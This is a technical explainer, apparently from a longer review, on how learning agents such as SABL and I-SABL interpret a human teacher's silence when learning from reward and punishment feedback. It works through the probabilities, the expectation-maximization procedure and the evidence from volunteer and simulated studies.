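Loftin et al. write that silence "can be as informative as explicit feedback" to a learner that knows the teacher's strategy, but this is true only in a limiting case. They describe the purest reward-focused strategy as μ+ = 0 and μ− = 1, which gives silence a likelihood ratio of ε/(1 − ε), the same as a punishment. This match requires only that μ+ = 0, because a teacher who always rewards what she thinks is correct is silent only when she thinks the action was wrong, even if she also punishes half of the mistakes she sees. The value of μ− then affects how often she is silent, but not what the learner can infer from it.

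Real teachers sometimes forget to give feedback, which quickly weakens silence as evidence. With μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, about 1.6 silences provide as much evidence as one punishment.

For a given ε, the likelihood ratio depends only on the quotient μ+/μ−, as dividing its top and bottom by μ− shows. A balanced teacher with rates of 0.1 and 0.4 and a reward-focused one with rates of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same quotient, so a single silence from either lowers the probability of the chosen edge from 0.25 to 0.09, though the reward-focused teacher is silent twice as often. Even the silence of the inactive teacher in the table, who responds to fewer than half of all actions, is informative, because she is silent 1.5 times as often after an action she considers wrong as after one she considers right.

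### What the model leaves out

In the dog game, one edge is right and the other three are equally wrong. But in many tasks, some actions are nearly as good as the best one, and teachers can't always tell which is best. He, Chen and An (2020) argue in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* that these teachers may reward a second-best action, punish the best one, or give no feedback because the situation confuses them. Silence that comes from doubt is evidence about the situation more than about the action. SABL would still multiply by the teacher's usual ratio, and it would use her usual error rate, ε, even where she is more likely to err.

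SABL also doesn't allow for degrees of praise. It can treat an action as more likely to be correct, but never as better than another correct action. Loftin and colleagues suggest that a designer could treat an emphatic reward as one that the teacher is less likely to give by mistake. If ε were 0.01 for a "Great!", the reward would raise the probability that the chosen edge is correct from 0.25 to 0.97 instead of 0.86. They doubt that emphasis is reliable enough for this, since a frustrated teacher may press harder or more often.

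Loftin et al. also assume that feedback depends only on the latest situation and action. That assumption suits the dog game better than a robot that makes many small movements in a row, as a pilot study by Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, suggests. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks and could take over whenever they liked. The researchers trained a separate program to estimate how each of the robot's movements compared with the best available one. These estimates were nearly the same whether or not people took over. But the robot's progress over a longer stretch did differ, as people tended to step in after it had stalled or lost ground.

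Eight people is a small sample, and taking over is more work than pressing a button, which may encourage people to wait. One small movement also changes a robot's prospects so little that its quality could hardly have predicted anything. But that is a reason to doubt that people judge such movements one at a time. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a replacement similar to the dog-game model. In their model, the person takes over with one probability if recent progress falls below a threshold and with another if it doesn't. Silence still has two rates, but they depend on whether the robot is stalled or advancing instead of whether an action is incorrect or correct. Silence is therefore evidence about the last stretch of behaviour, not the last movement.

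SABL also needs the teacher to keep the same strategy throughout. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people's reactions to the same step depended on how well the learner had behaved earlier. Even a teacher who only becomes sparing with rewards can mislead SABL. If μ+ rises from 0.1 to 0.7 once the dog is doing well, but SABL continues to use 0.1, a correct run gets about five silences for every two rewards. SABL subtracts 9.1 points for the five silences and adds only 5.9 for the two rewards, so the dog gradually loses confidence in a run that its teacher is happy with.

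### Silence as one of the teacher's options

The dog-game model fits one kind of task with two buttons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a more general way to learn from what people do, including what they do when they aren't trying to teach. They treat any behaviour as a choice from a set of options, many of which nobody ever lists. The learner has to know this choice set, C, and a "grounding function", ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do. It then assumes that the person tends to choose options whose translations she values:

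P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option she chose, r is the reward function she has in mind, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β describes how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β increases she picks worse options less often. The learner applies Bayes' rule to find which reward functions would make her choice likely.

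For a person watching a robot with an off switch, doing nothing is a choice. Switching the robot off makes it stay where it is, and leaving it alone lets it carry on. If she leaves it alone, she probably values what it is about to do more than having it stop. Her silence therefore counts in favour of the robot's behaviour, as silence from a punishment-focused teacher does.

For reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues include only the two buttons in the choice set. Reward translates into what the robot did, and punishment into what the person had expected it to do. Silence can be added as a third option, but it needs a translation too. If it stands for what the robot did, it is always mild praise. If it stands for what she expected, it is always mild criticism. Neither translation suits every teacher, and μ+ and μ− fill this gap:

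P(silence) = μ+ × P(she judges the action correct) + μ− × P(she judges it incorrect)

The formula for two buttons also gives a reason for the teacher's errors. If she can only reward or punish, she picks the wrong one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in value between what the robot did and what she expected. When βΔ is 2.94, this probability is 0.05, the ε of the example. Loftin and colleagues in effect assume that every judgment is equally easy. In Jeon and colleagues' version, ε rises towards one half as the two actions get closer in value and the judgment gets harder, which partly answers the objection about near-best actions.

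Effort matters as well. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a person who watches a robot and may take over. They argue that when she doesn't, the robot's actions were already good enough, and in tasks with a fixed list of actions they train the program as though "no intervention" were one more item on the list. The probability that she takes over is

Φ(value of her own action − value she expects from the robot's action − c)

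where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero, and c is the effort of taking over. With c = 1, she leaves the robot alone 84% of the time when its action is as good as hers and 16% of the time when hers is better by 2. Silence is then about five times as likely when the robot is doing well. With c = 3, the figures are 99.9% and 84%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. The more trouble it is to respond, the less a learner can conclude from the lack of a response. In this model silence never counts against the robot, because the person has no treat to withhold.

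A learner can also go wrong by assuming that a person had options she didn't have. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches someone buy an expensive packet of peanuts and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, when she had no real chance to assess the cheaper packet. In the worst case, her choice is the worst for her true goals among the options the robot believes she had, and the robot moves strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. A learner could make the same mistake with a teacher who never found the punishment button, by taking her silence after an error as a decision not to punish. SABL would avoid this without knowing about the button if it used her actual rates. Her μ− is 1, so her silence counts against the action unless she also never gives rewards.

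## How can a learner work out the strategy while it learns the task?

SABL needs the teacher's two silence rates before training starts, but nobody knows them for a new teacher. The learner could try to estimate them during training, but this is circular. It needs the rates to interpret silence, and to measure them it has to sort its past actions into correct and incorrect ones, which requires knowing the task it is trying to learn.

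The learner can start with explicit feedback. A reward is equally strong evidence for an action however often the teacher stays silent, so the learner can find the correct action in a few situations from this feedback alone. It can then check when she stayed silent in those situations. Loftin et al. point out that one such situation is enough to begin inferring the strategy. If she responded more often to the correct action than to the incorrect ones, she is probably reward-focused. The model assumes that a teacher has the same habits in every situation, so the learner can use this finding to interpret all her other silences.

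### An example with three candidate strategies

Suppose the dog's program starts with three equally probable strategies: balanced (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.1), reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) and punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1), all with ε = 0.05. The first time a rat comes in from the left, the dog runs up and the teacher does nothing. The next two times, the dog runs left and gets a reward. The two rewards raise the odds that "left" is correct from 1:3 to 361:3, a probability of over 99%, so we can treat "left" as correct and conclude that the earlier silence followed a mistake.

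| Strategy | Probability of a reward after a correct run | Probability of silence after an incorrect run | Two rewards and one silence | Probability of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.855 | 0.10 | 0.855² × 0.10 = 0.073 | 0.10 |
| Reward-focused | 0.855 | 0.86 | 0.855² × 0.86 = 0.629 | 0.89 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.095² × 0.14 = 0.001 | 0.002 |

Each value in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of all three products. The two rewards nearly rule out the punishment-focused strategy. The silence makes the balanced strategy less likely than the remaining one, because a balanced teacher would probably have punished the run upwards.

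Now a rat comes in from above for the first time. The dog runs right, and the teacher is silent again. To interpret the silence, the program averages its probability over the three strategies, weighted by the last column. The average is 0.137 if "right" is correct and 0.780 if it isn't. The probability of "right" therefore drops from 0.25 to about 0.055, almost as low as the 0.05 that SABL reaches when its designer has specified that the teacher is reward-focused.

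If this had been the first step of training, the silence would have left the probability of "right" at 0.25. With equal weights on the three strategies, the average probability of silence is 0.37 whether "right" is correct or not, because the reward-focused and punishment-focused readings cancel out. The silence would still have been evidence about the teacher's strategy. An untrained dog is wrong three times in four, so teachers who ignore mistakes are the most likely to stay silent. After one such silence, the reward-focused strategy has a probability of 0.62, the punishment-focused one 0.29 and the balanced one 0.09.

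Rewards are also direct evidence about the strategy. In this model, a balanced or reward-focused teacher is nine times as likely as a punishment-focused one to give a reward, whether or not the action was correct. So the learner can start to narrow down the strategy before it is sure of any correct action.

### From three strategies to all of them

Real silence rates can take any value between 0 and 1. Inferring SABL, or I-SABL, allows for this by considering every pair of rates and treating all pairs as equally probable at the start. It looks for the policy λ that makes the teacher's responses so far, h, most probable once all the strategies s have been added up:

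best policy = the λ with the largest Σ p(h, s | λ)

For continuous rates, the sum becomes an integral over a square with μ+ along one side and μ− along the other.

SABL could handle the dog's twelve situations one at a time because its designer supplied the teacher's strategy. When the strategy is unknown, the program can't treat the situations separately. If it revises its estimate of which run is correct for rats from the left, its estimate of the teacher's strategy changes, and so does its interpretation of her silences in every other situation. It would have to score each of the nearly 17 million policies as a whole. Loftin and colleagues also simulated tasks with 20 situations and four actions, which have about a trillion possible policies.

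To avoid this, they use expectation maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for estimating one unknown when another is hidden. Here the policy is the unknown to estimate, and the two silence rates are hidden. The program starts with a guess at the policy and alternates between two steps:

1. Assume the guessed policy is right, which sorts all past actions into correct and incorrect ones. Weight every pair of silence rates by how probable it makes the teacher's responses.
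2. Using these weights, find the policy that best explains the responses on average, and make it the new guess.

The program stops when its guess no longer changes. The second step takes little computation because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The probability of the whole history is a product with one factor for each situation, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the program can choose the best action in each situation separately. In the dog game, it compares four scores in each of twelve situations.

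I-SABL repeats the whole procedure after every step of training, each time from a new random policy. SABL can discard feedback once it has updated its probabilities, but I-SABL has to keep a record, because a new estimate of the teacher's strategy can change what an earlier silence implies. The record only needs to count the rewards, punishments and silences for each situation and action. The designer must still supply ε, because I-SABL estimates only the two silence rates.

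### How silences add or subtract points

Loftin and colleagues' derivation reduces the second step to a simple rule. In each situation, choose the action with the highest score:

score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

The two coefficients are

α = ln[(1 − ε)/ε] × ∫∫ p(h | μ+, μ−, λ) dμ+ dμ−

β = ∫∫ p(h | μ+, μ−, λ) × ln(likelihood ratio of silence) dμ+ dμ−

where λ is the current guess at the policy and both integrals cover all silence rates from 0 to 1. Dividing both coefficients by the integral in α doesn't change which action wins, and it makes them easier to understand. Then α is ln[(1 − ε)/ε], or 2.94 points when ε = 0.05, exactly as in SABL. β becomes the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio of silence, with the most weight on the strategies that best explain the teacher's behaviour so far. SABL uses the same score, except that its designer fixes the value of a silence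 in advance.

If the teacher has mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, strategies in which silence is rarer after a correct action than after a mistake get most of the weight. Their likelihood ratios are below 1, so the logarithms are negative, and each silence lowers the score of the action it followed. If the teacher instead punishes mistakes and ignores correct actions, the weight shifts to strategies with ratios above 1, which makes β positive. Before I-SABL has any feedback, the positive and negative logarithms cancel and β is zero, so it begins by ignoring silence. In the example with three strategies, β is about −1.62 after the two rewards and the silence, compared with −1.82 for a learner that is certain the teacher is reward-focused.

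I-SABL therefore learns little from silence until explicit feedback has made the correct action clear in a few situations, so Loftin and colleagues expect its advantage over SABL to be largest late in training.

### Listing every combination

In the 15-by-15 grid, the teacher could have only 192 policies in mind, so Loftin et al. didn't use EM. Their program considered the same three strategies as the example above, which gives 192 × 3 = 576 combinations of policy and strategy. After each step, it used the teacher's latest response to update its probabilities for the policy and the strategy. With so few combinations, it didn't need to store the history or guess a starting policy.

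The researchers produced the 192 policies by writing a reward function for each combination of goal and obstacles and computing the best policy for each in advance. Each function gave 1 for reaching the goal, −100 for entering a forbidden obstacle and 0 otherwise. The learner never received these rewards during training and could use only the simulated teacher's feedback.

The grid makes it easier to learn the strategy and the task together, because feedback on one square also gives the learner information about others. When the learner reaches a new square and the teacher says nothing, it may already have a good idea whether its step was correct, and it can then use her silence to work out her strategy.

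An instruction could give the learner the same kind of head start. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues) describes a simulated dog that receives commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room". Before the teacher gives any feedback, a language model assigns a probability to each possible task, and the model improves as the dog learns more commands. If the dog is already fairly sure what a command means, it can judge whether many of its own steps are right and use those judgments to interpret the teacher's silence.

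### When the teacher hardly presses anything

If the teacher gives too few rewards or punishments, the learner may be unable to tell two opposite explanations of her silence apart. This is clearest in a task with only two actions per situation, when the learner has seen nothing but silence. The actions it tried may have been wrong and the teacher ignores mistakes, or they may have been right and she ignores correct actions. If we swap which action is correct in every situation and also swap μ+ with μ−, the probability of every silence stays the same, so no number of silences can decide between the two explanations. A single reward or punishment favours one of them. With four actions, the symmetry disappears because one action is correct and three are not, but the learner then depends heavily on its assumptions about which strategies are common.

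Inactive teachers were rare in the dog game, so Loftin et al. left them out of the grid experiment. This is risky because a program limited to the other three strategies can't represent a teacher who isn't responding, so it must treat a long silence as feedback. A balanced teacher is silent only a tenth of the time. Five silences in a row are therefore about 59,000 times less probable from her than from a reward-focused teacher who thinks all five steps were wrong, or a punishment-focused teacher who thinks all five were right. Adding a fourth strategy, with a 0.9 rate of silence after both right and wrong steps, would fix this and raise the number of combinations from 576 to 768.

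Peng and colleagues found that inactive teaching can be the norm. They had 30 Mechanical Turk workers train the dog to carry out three commands in a house with coloured rooms. In their breakdown by command, 249 of 307 training runs (81%) were inactive, 42 were punishment-focused, 11 were reward-focused and 5 were balanced. A second breakdown, by the dog's speed and step size, adds up to 352 runs. The researchers don't explain the difference, but the inactive share is almost the same at 82%. They think the dog was so often right without help that people felt little need to reward it.

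The share of inactive runs also depended on how the dog moved, rising from 67% when it took small, slow steps to 96% when it took large, fast ones. A teacher who has to judge many steps in quick succession can't press a button after each one, even if she wants to. A learner should therefore be ready to estimate the same teacher's silence rates again when the task changes.

The version of I-SABL that considers all silence rates works better with inactive teachers, because it can infer that the teacher is often silent after both correct and incorrect actions, and so give silence little weight. It then learns almost entirely from the few responses the teacher gives.

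### When a wrong guess confirms itself

EM never makes its guess worse, but it can stop at a policy that isn't the best one, known as a local optimum. In I-SABL, this can happen when a wrong policy and a wrong strategy each make the other seem more likely.

Suppose the teacher may again be using any of the three candidate strategies, and has rewarded one run and stayed silent after one run in each of two other situations. If EM's random starting policy includes both runs that were met with silence, the program treats them as correct and assigns a probability of 0.74 to the teacher being punishment-focused. β is then about +1, so each silence supports the run it followed, and the program keeps both runs and stops. If the starting policy includes neither run, the program estimates that the teacher is almost certainly reward-focused, β is about −1.8, and it rejects both runs. The teacher's responses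 are nearly seven times as probable under the second result, but EM can't reach it from the first starting policy.

Only one random policy in sixteen includes both silent runs, and I-SABL draws a new random policy after every step, so the mistake will probably not last. Starting from several random policies at each step and keeping the best result would make the mistake even rarer.

If the list of strategies is short, a designer could avoid EM even in the dog game. She could run one copy of SABL for each strategy, weight each copy by how well it has predicted the teacher's responses, and take the weighted average of their probabilities for each edge. Three copies would store 144 probabilities in total. The average gives the most probable action in each situation, which is all the dog needs to choose its next run, though these actions together may differ from the most probable policy as a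 whole.

### When the strategy changes

I-SABL assumes that the teacher keeps one strategy for the whole session, so if she changes, it averages her old and new habits. Suppose a teacher stays silent after 10% of the first 40 correct runs and 70% of the next 40, and after 90% of mistakes throughout. Over the whole session, her silence rate for correct runs is 40%. With that rate and ε = 0.05, I-SABL subtracts about 0.72 points from an action's score for each silence. Her current habits justify subtracting only 0.23, so I-SABL still treats silence as stronger evidence of a mistake than it is. A SABL learner that kept using the original 10% would do much worse, subtracting 1.82.

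In the house task, many changes of strategy came after the dog had succeeded. Peng and colleagues found strategy changes in 21 of the tasks that a worker trained more than once. In 71% of the changes, a reward-focused or punishment-focused teacher became inactive. In 90% of the cases where a punishment-focused teacher became inactive, the dog had already learned to carry out the command. The researchers' explanation is that people had stopped teaching and were silent because they now trusted the dog enough, at least for the moment, to test it.

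Loftin and colleagues say their model could be extended to cover such changes but don't attempt it. One simple option is to give old feedback less weight when estimating the silence rates. Another is to assume a small chance at every step that the teacher switches to a different strategy. Both would make the estimate less precise for the majority of teachers, who never change strategy.

The problem is harder if the meaning of the button presses also changes. In the experiment from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, people tended to react positively to a step when the dog had behaved badly before, and negatively to the same step when it hadn't. If a reward means "better than last time", an action that earned one may still be wrong. I-SABL would then misjudge which of the teacher's silences followed correct actions, so its estimate of her strategy would also be wrong.

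### Later methods

Few later methods estimate when a teacher tends to stay silent, and examples in large or continuous tasks are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026.

The most direct successor to I-SABL is the method that He and colleagues developed for teachers who are unsure which action is best. In their version of the dog game, each rat appears at one of six points along an edge, and the dog chooses one of those points. The teacher is most likely to reward the point she prefers. Rewards become less common with distance from that point, following a bell-shaped curve, while punishments become more common. The rest of the time, she is silent. Suppose she rewards her preferred point 90% of the time and never punishes more than 20% of runs. If the curve has a standard deviation of one point, she is silent after about 10% of runs to her preferred point, 37% of runs that miss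 it by one point, 70% that miss by two and 79% that miss by three. Silence therefore suggests both that the dog was wrong and how far off it was.

The learner has to estimate the width of this curve along with the teacher's two response rates. Averaging over all possible widths, as I-SABL does with silence rates, is impractical because the width has no upper limit. He and colleagues instead hold the width fixed while EM updates the policy, then adjust the width in small steps to match how quickly the teacher's feedback changes with distance.

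Their formula cannot describe a teacher who responds to very good and very bad actions but is silent about those in between, even though confused silence was one of their reasons for building the model. As an action gets further from the action the teacher prefers, the probability of silence can only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same. The method still needs a fixed list of actions.

*Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) extends SABL to estimate how the environment works and what each task requires, rather than the teacher's habits. The program learns from both the teacher's demonstrations and feedback. The probabilities of reward and punishment depend on the action's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it is than the alternatives, and the remaining probability is again assigned to silence.

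*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates how consistently each teacher judges actions. It also uses EM, but reverses the roles by treating whether an action was correct as the hidden quantity and the teacher's consistency as the unknown to estimate. The calculation uses only the numbers of positive and negative responses, so silence doesn't affect it. The two approaches complement each other because this method estimates something close to the error rate that I-SABL needs from its designer.

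In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues still listed learners that identify a teacher's type of feedback and adapt to it in real time as a direction for future research. More recent work often leaves such choices to the designer. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a robot learns from a person's brain signals, and the researchers set the weight of those signals in advance, using 0.1 by default and also trying 0.4 and 0.7. *MILE* (2025) and *Q-OIL* (2026) model why a person does nothing, but in a setting where people take over a robot's controls rather than reward and punish it.

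Loftin and colleagues suggested how to extend I-SABL to tasks with too many situations to list. A neural network would represent the policy, and training would adjust it to make the teacher's responses, including her silences, as probable as possible. The training target could be the score that EM maximizes in the dog game. Unlike a table, the network could apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. But early in training it would also apply its mistakes to similar situations, which would distort the estimate of the teacher's strategy. I-SABL can recover from such errors by starting again from a random policy after every response. Retraining a large network that often, while the teacher waits for the next action, would take much more computation.

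## How much does interpreting silence improve learning?

Loftin and colleagues tested their programs with human volunteers and in simulations where another program played the teacher. The volunteers in the dog game did not know that the dogs they were teaching ran on different programs. SABL and I-SABL did better than simple averaging, but only some of these comparisons show whether interpreting silence was the reason.

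### What zeros do to an average

The baseline programs were M−0, which skips silent steps as TAMER does, and M+0, which averages them in as zeros, as COBOT did. COBOT was a software agent in LambdaMOO, an online chat community. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that it received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users in five months. That is about a dozen per user, so silence must have been by far the most common response to its actions. COBOT's researchers had trouble with dwindling feedback, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

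Zeros become a problem when feedback dwindles, because each correct run without a reward lowers M+0's average. If a satisfied teacher has rewarded nine of 25 correct runs to the left, M+0's average for running left is 9/25 = 0.36, while M−0's is still 1. Teachers often give less feedback as training goes on. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people trained a TAMER learner under four conditions, and in all of them the number of steps with feedback rose early in training and then fell sharply.

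In the dog game, the shrinking average does less harm than one might expect. An untried edge has a value of 0, while an edge that has been rewarded once keeps an average above 0 however many zeros follow. M+0 always picks the edge with the highest average, so it keeps running left and never tries an edge that might end up with a higher one.

A program that sometimes tries edges at random could stop choosing the correct action for a while. If the dog ran up and the teacher rewarded it by mistake, "up" would average 1, above the 0.36 for "left". But if she stayed silent after the next two runs up, "up" would fall to 0.33 and the dog would run left again. In M−0, both edges would stay at 1, and her silence would never break the tie. Averaging in zeros is a crude way to handle silence, but it isn't clearly worse than skipping it.

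### The first volunteer study

The first study had 126 participants, of whom 71 finished training at least one dog. Each session used SABL, M−0 or M+0, in random order. The second study compared SABL with I-SABL and had 43 participants, of whom 26 finished at least one session. The table shows how often each program learned the correct edge for all twelve situations.

| Program | First study | Second study |
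|---|---|---|
| M−0 | 17% | not tested |
| M+0 | 19% | not tested |
| SABL | 53% | 23% |
| I-SABL | not tested | 50% |

SABL did much better than the other two algorithms in the first study. If the 144 sessions were divided evenly among the three, SABL succeeded in about 25 of its 48, compared with eight or nine for each of the others. It also took significantly fewer steps to reach 75% and 100% accuracy, and its teachers ended their sessions sooner.

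None of this lead came from interpreting silence. Loftin et al. ran SABL with μ+ = μ− = 0.1, which gives silence a likelihood ratio of 1, so SABL ignored silence, as M−0 did. With these settings, SABL picks the edge with the highest total of rewards minus punishments.

If teachers made no mistakes and pressed at most one button per run, all three programs would make the same choices, except perhaps when edges tied. Each would keep rewarded edges above zero and punished edges below zero, with untried edges in between. Apart from ties and chance, SABL's lead must therefore come from how it handles mistakes and repeated presses.

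Repeated presses matter because SABL uses only the last press in each run, while M−0 and M+0 add them all up. If the volunteer who gave up to five rewards for a single success mistakenly gave five for a wrong run, M−0 would record +5, and she would need five single punishments to bring the average back to zero, compared with one under SABL. If she corrects an accidental reward at once, the two presses cancel in M−0 and M+0, and her correction is lost.

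An average also doesn't show how many times a teacher has given the same feedback. Suppose that, for the same rat, she has punished the dog once for running to each of the four edges, including the correct one by mistake. In M−0 each edge has an average of −1. If the dog runs to a wrong edge again and she punishes it again, that edge's average is still −1, so the program is no less likely to choose it. SABL lowers the edge's score with each punishment and tries another edge.

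At the volunteers' estimated error rate of 0.085, a teacher has about a two-in-three chance of making a wrong first button press in at least one of the twelve situations. A learner has to recover from every such mistake to reach 100%.

The first study is good evidence for counting button presses instead of averaging numbers. A programmer could have made the same improvement without a theory of teaching strategies, by having M−0 use the last press in each run and add up the results. In the dog game, that program would have chosen the same edges as this version of SABL.

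### The second volunteer study

Only the second study tested the interpretation of silence with people. It compared SABL, which again ignored silence, with I-SABL, which interpreted it. I-SABL learned the complete policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The two took about equally long to reach 50% and 75% accuracy, but I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps to reach 100%, and the researchers had expected its advantage to appear late.

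Silence might matter most for the last few situations because a learner that ignores it can take a long time to recover from a mistaken reward. Suppose a reward-focused teacher (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9, ε = 0.05) accidentally rewards the dog for running the wrong way. A learner that ignores silence will repeat this run until she has punished it as often as she has rewarded it. She punishes only 9.5% of wrong runs and mistakenly rewards another 4.5%, so this takes 20 more runs on average. If each situation comes up once every twelve rats, that is about eight minutes of training. A learner that knows her strategy subtracts 1.82 points for each silence, so two silences outweigh the 2.94 points from the reward and it tries another edge.

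SABL's results also suggest that silence matters. It learned the full policy in 53% of sessions in the first study but only 23% in the second, though the program was the same. Loftin and colleagues think this is because reward-focused teaching was more common in the second study, where 75% of sessions began that way, compared with 44% in the first. The explanation is plausible, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear how they were recruited, since Loftin and colleagues write that the second group came only from dog-training forums, while the later journal article lists the same university and dog-training sources for both.

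The difference between I-SABL and SABL is better evidence because the same study tested both programs, but it is still imprecise. If the 83 sessions were evenly divided and independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 27-point gap would run from about 7 to 47 points. The sessions were not independent, because 26 people contributed an average of more than three each, so one patient teacher with a very consistent strategy could have trained several successful dogs.

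Dropouts could also have distorted the result, since 17 of the 43 participants never finished a session. Loftin and colleagues told people to stop when the dog had learned the task or seemed unable to learn more. If people were more likely to quit without declaring the session complete when the dog was doing badly, more of the weaker program's failures went uncounted, and the true gap is larger. But some people may have left during the tutorial, before they had seen either program.

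I-SABL's lead could also depend on how SABL chose between equally probable edges, which the published algorithm doesn't specify. If SABL always takes the first on a fixed list, a dog that starts by running the wrong way will do so about seven times before the reward-focused teacher in the example presses anything. Choosing at random would avoid much of this delay. Part of I-SABL's lead could therefore come from trying something else after a silence, which doesn't require knowing the teacher's strategy.

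The study also doesn't show that the learner had to work out each teacher's strategy. Three quarters of the sessions began as reward-focused, so a version of SABL with that strategy built in might have done as well as I-SABL, but the researchers didn't test this version with people. They also left out M−0 and M+0. They expect that both would have been hampered by the scarcity of explicit feedback, as SABL was, but acknowledge that they can't compare either program directly with I-SABL.

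### Simulated teachers in one-step tasks

Simulations can vary the teacher's habits much more widely than a study with 43 volunteers. Loftin and colleagues ran I-SABL and SABL on contextual bandit tasks with 2 to 20 situations and two to four actions. The simulated teacher picked a target policy at random and responded according to the formulas that both programs use. Its error rate was 0.2, and its silence rates ranged from 0 to 0.8 across runs. SABL again assumed that both silence rates were 0.1.

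I-SABL found the target policy in fewer steps than SABL, and its advantage grew with the difference between the teacher's rates of silence after correct and incorrect actions. When the rates were equal, I-SABL did about as well as SABL. A learner can therefore allow for silence being informative without losing much if it isn't.

Two features of the design probably made silence more useful than it would be in a real session. In these runs, the learners acted at random throughout and kept an estimate of the best policy without acting on it. With four actions, such a learner is wrong three times in four, however much it has learned. A teacher with μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.8 would then be silent after 56% of the learner's actions, compared with only 28% if the learner followed its own estimate and was right nine times in ten.

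The error rate of 0.2 is also more than twice the volunteers' estimated rate. Errors weaken all of a teacher's feedback, but they weaken button presses more than silence. For the same teacher, a silence provides 59% as much evidence as a punishment when the error rate ε is 0.05, and 73% as much when ε is 0.2. Interpreting silence therefore makes up for more of the learner's loss when the teacher is unreliable, provided the learner has the correct error rate, as both programs did in these runs.

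The researchers tested only pairs of silence rates that added up to 1 or less, which excluded every inactive teacher.

### What a wrong assumption costs

The 15-by-15 grid shows what happens when a learner is wrong about its teacher's strategy. The simulated teachers had the same silence rates as the three candidate strategies in the earlier example, and judged 5% of steps wrongly. Loftin and colleagues measured how many steps each learner took before it rated the correct policy as the most likely of the 192. The numbers in brackets are the rewards and punishments it had received by then.

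| Learner | Balanced teacher | Reward-focused teacher | Punishment-focused teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44.4 (39.1) | 68.7 (54.1) | 76.2 (14.8) |
| SABL assuming balanced | 46.7 (40.5) | 152.8 (71.4) | 190.9 (37.4) |
| SABL assuming reward-focused | 67.3 (60.0) | 65.0 (50.8) | usually failed |
| SABL assuming punishment-focused | 65.6 (58.1) | usually failed | 51.3 (11.1) |

With a reward-focused teacher, the learner that ignored silence took 152.8 ± 27.9 steps, more than twice as many as I-SABL's 68.7 ± 20.5. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. I-SABL was nearly as fast as SABL with the correct strategy built in, so having to infer the strategy slowed it only slightly in this small task.

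The learner that ignored silence also behaved worse while it was learning. The simulated reward-focused teacher responds to 86% of correct steps and 14% of incorrect ones, so we can estimate how many steps were correct from the share that received feedback. By this estimate, about 90% of I-SABL's steps were correct, compared with 45% for the learner that ignored silence. The teacher was silent after most mistakes, and silence did little to make that learner change course.

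I-SABL clearly saved the reward-focused teacher time, but it isn't clear that it saved any button presses, because the intervals for the number of presses (54.1 ± 17.7 and 71.4 ± 18.2) overlap considerably. With I-SABL, the punishment-focused teacher needed 14.8 presses instead of 37.4. As the learner improves, this teacher has less to punish and is silent more often, which I-SABL can interpret as approval.

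Learners did far worse when they assumed the opposite of the teacher's strategy than when they ignored silence. A learner that expected punishments from a reward-focused teacher, or rewards from a punishment-focused one, failed to find the correct policy in most runs because it interpreted silent disapproval as approval, or silent approval as disapproval.

With a balanced teacher, a learner that made the wrong assumption about silence took about 20 extra steps. Loftin and colleagues report that this difference was not significant and conclude that SABL with a reward-focused setting does not do significantly worse with balanced teachers. But the averages differ by 44%, and the interval for the slower learner is 67.3 ± 21.1 steps, so the results are compatible with either no slowdown or a substantial one. The teacher was silent only about a tenth of the time, which limited how often the learner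 could misinterpret her silence.

Whether interpreting silence is worthwhile depends on the teacher. We can estimate its average effect by weighting the grid results by how often people used balanced and reward-focused strategies in the dog game, leaving out the few sessions with other strategies.

| Learner | Volunteers' mix | Mechanical Turk mix |
|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 58 steps | 48 steps |
| SABL assuming balanced | 108 steps | 60 steps |
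| SABL assuming reward-focused | 66 steps | 67 steps |

For the volunteers, who were mostly reward-focused, even always assuming that silence means "wrong" works much better than ignoring it. For the Turk workers, who were mostly balanced, ignoring silence works slightly better than that assumption. I-SABL does best in both groups, though its advantage over ignoring silence is 50 steps for the volunteers and 12 for the Turk workers.

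These estimates assume that real teachers are as consistent as the simulated ones. The researchers chose extreme silence rates partly to bring out differences between the programs, though they had seen preferences this strong among their volunteers. A silence from the simulated reward-focused teacher provides about 62% as much evidence as a punishment, but that falls to about a third for a milder teacher with silence rates of 0.2 and 0.6. I-SABL was also given the teacher's exact error rate and a list of three strategies, one of which had her exact silence rates, whereas a person's habits would match none of the three exactly.

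The simulated teachers also followed the model that the learners used to interpret them. The simulation left out fatigue, changes of strategy and late reactions, and the teachers judged each step by itself. The grid results therefore show that the calculations work when the model is right, and how much a wrong strategy setting then harms learning, but they can't show whether human teachers follow the model.

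Another limitation is that the tasks were small. The learner had to distinguish only 192 policies, for which eight reliable yes-or-no answers would be enough. The dog game has many more policies but only twelve situations, and the dog soon meets each of them again. In a task where situations rarely repeat, the learner could not compare the teacher's responses to different actions in the same situation, so it would have to judge from similar ones.

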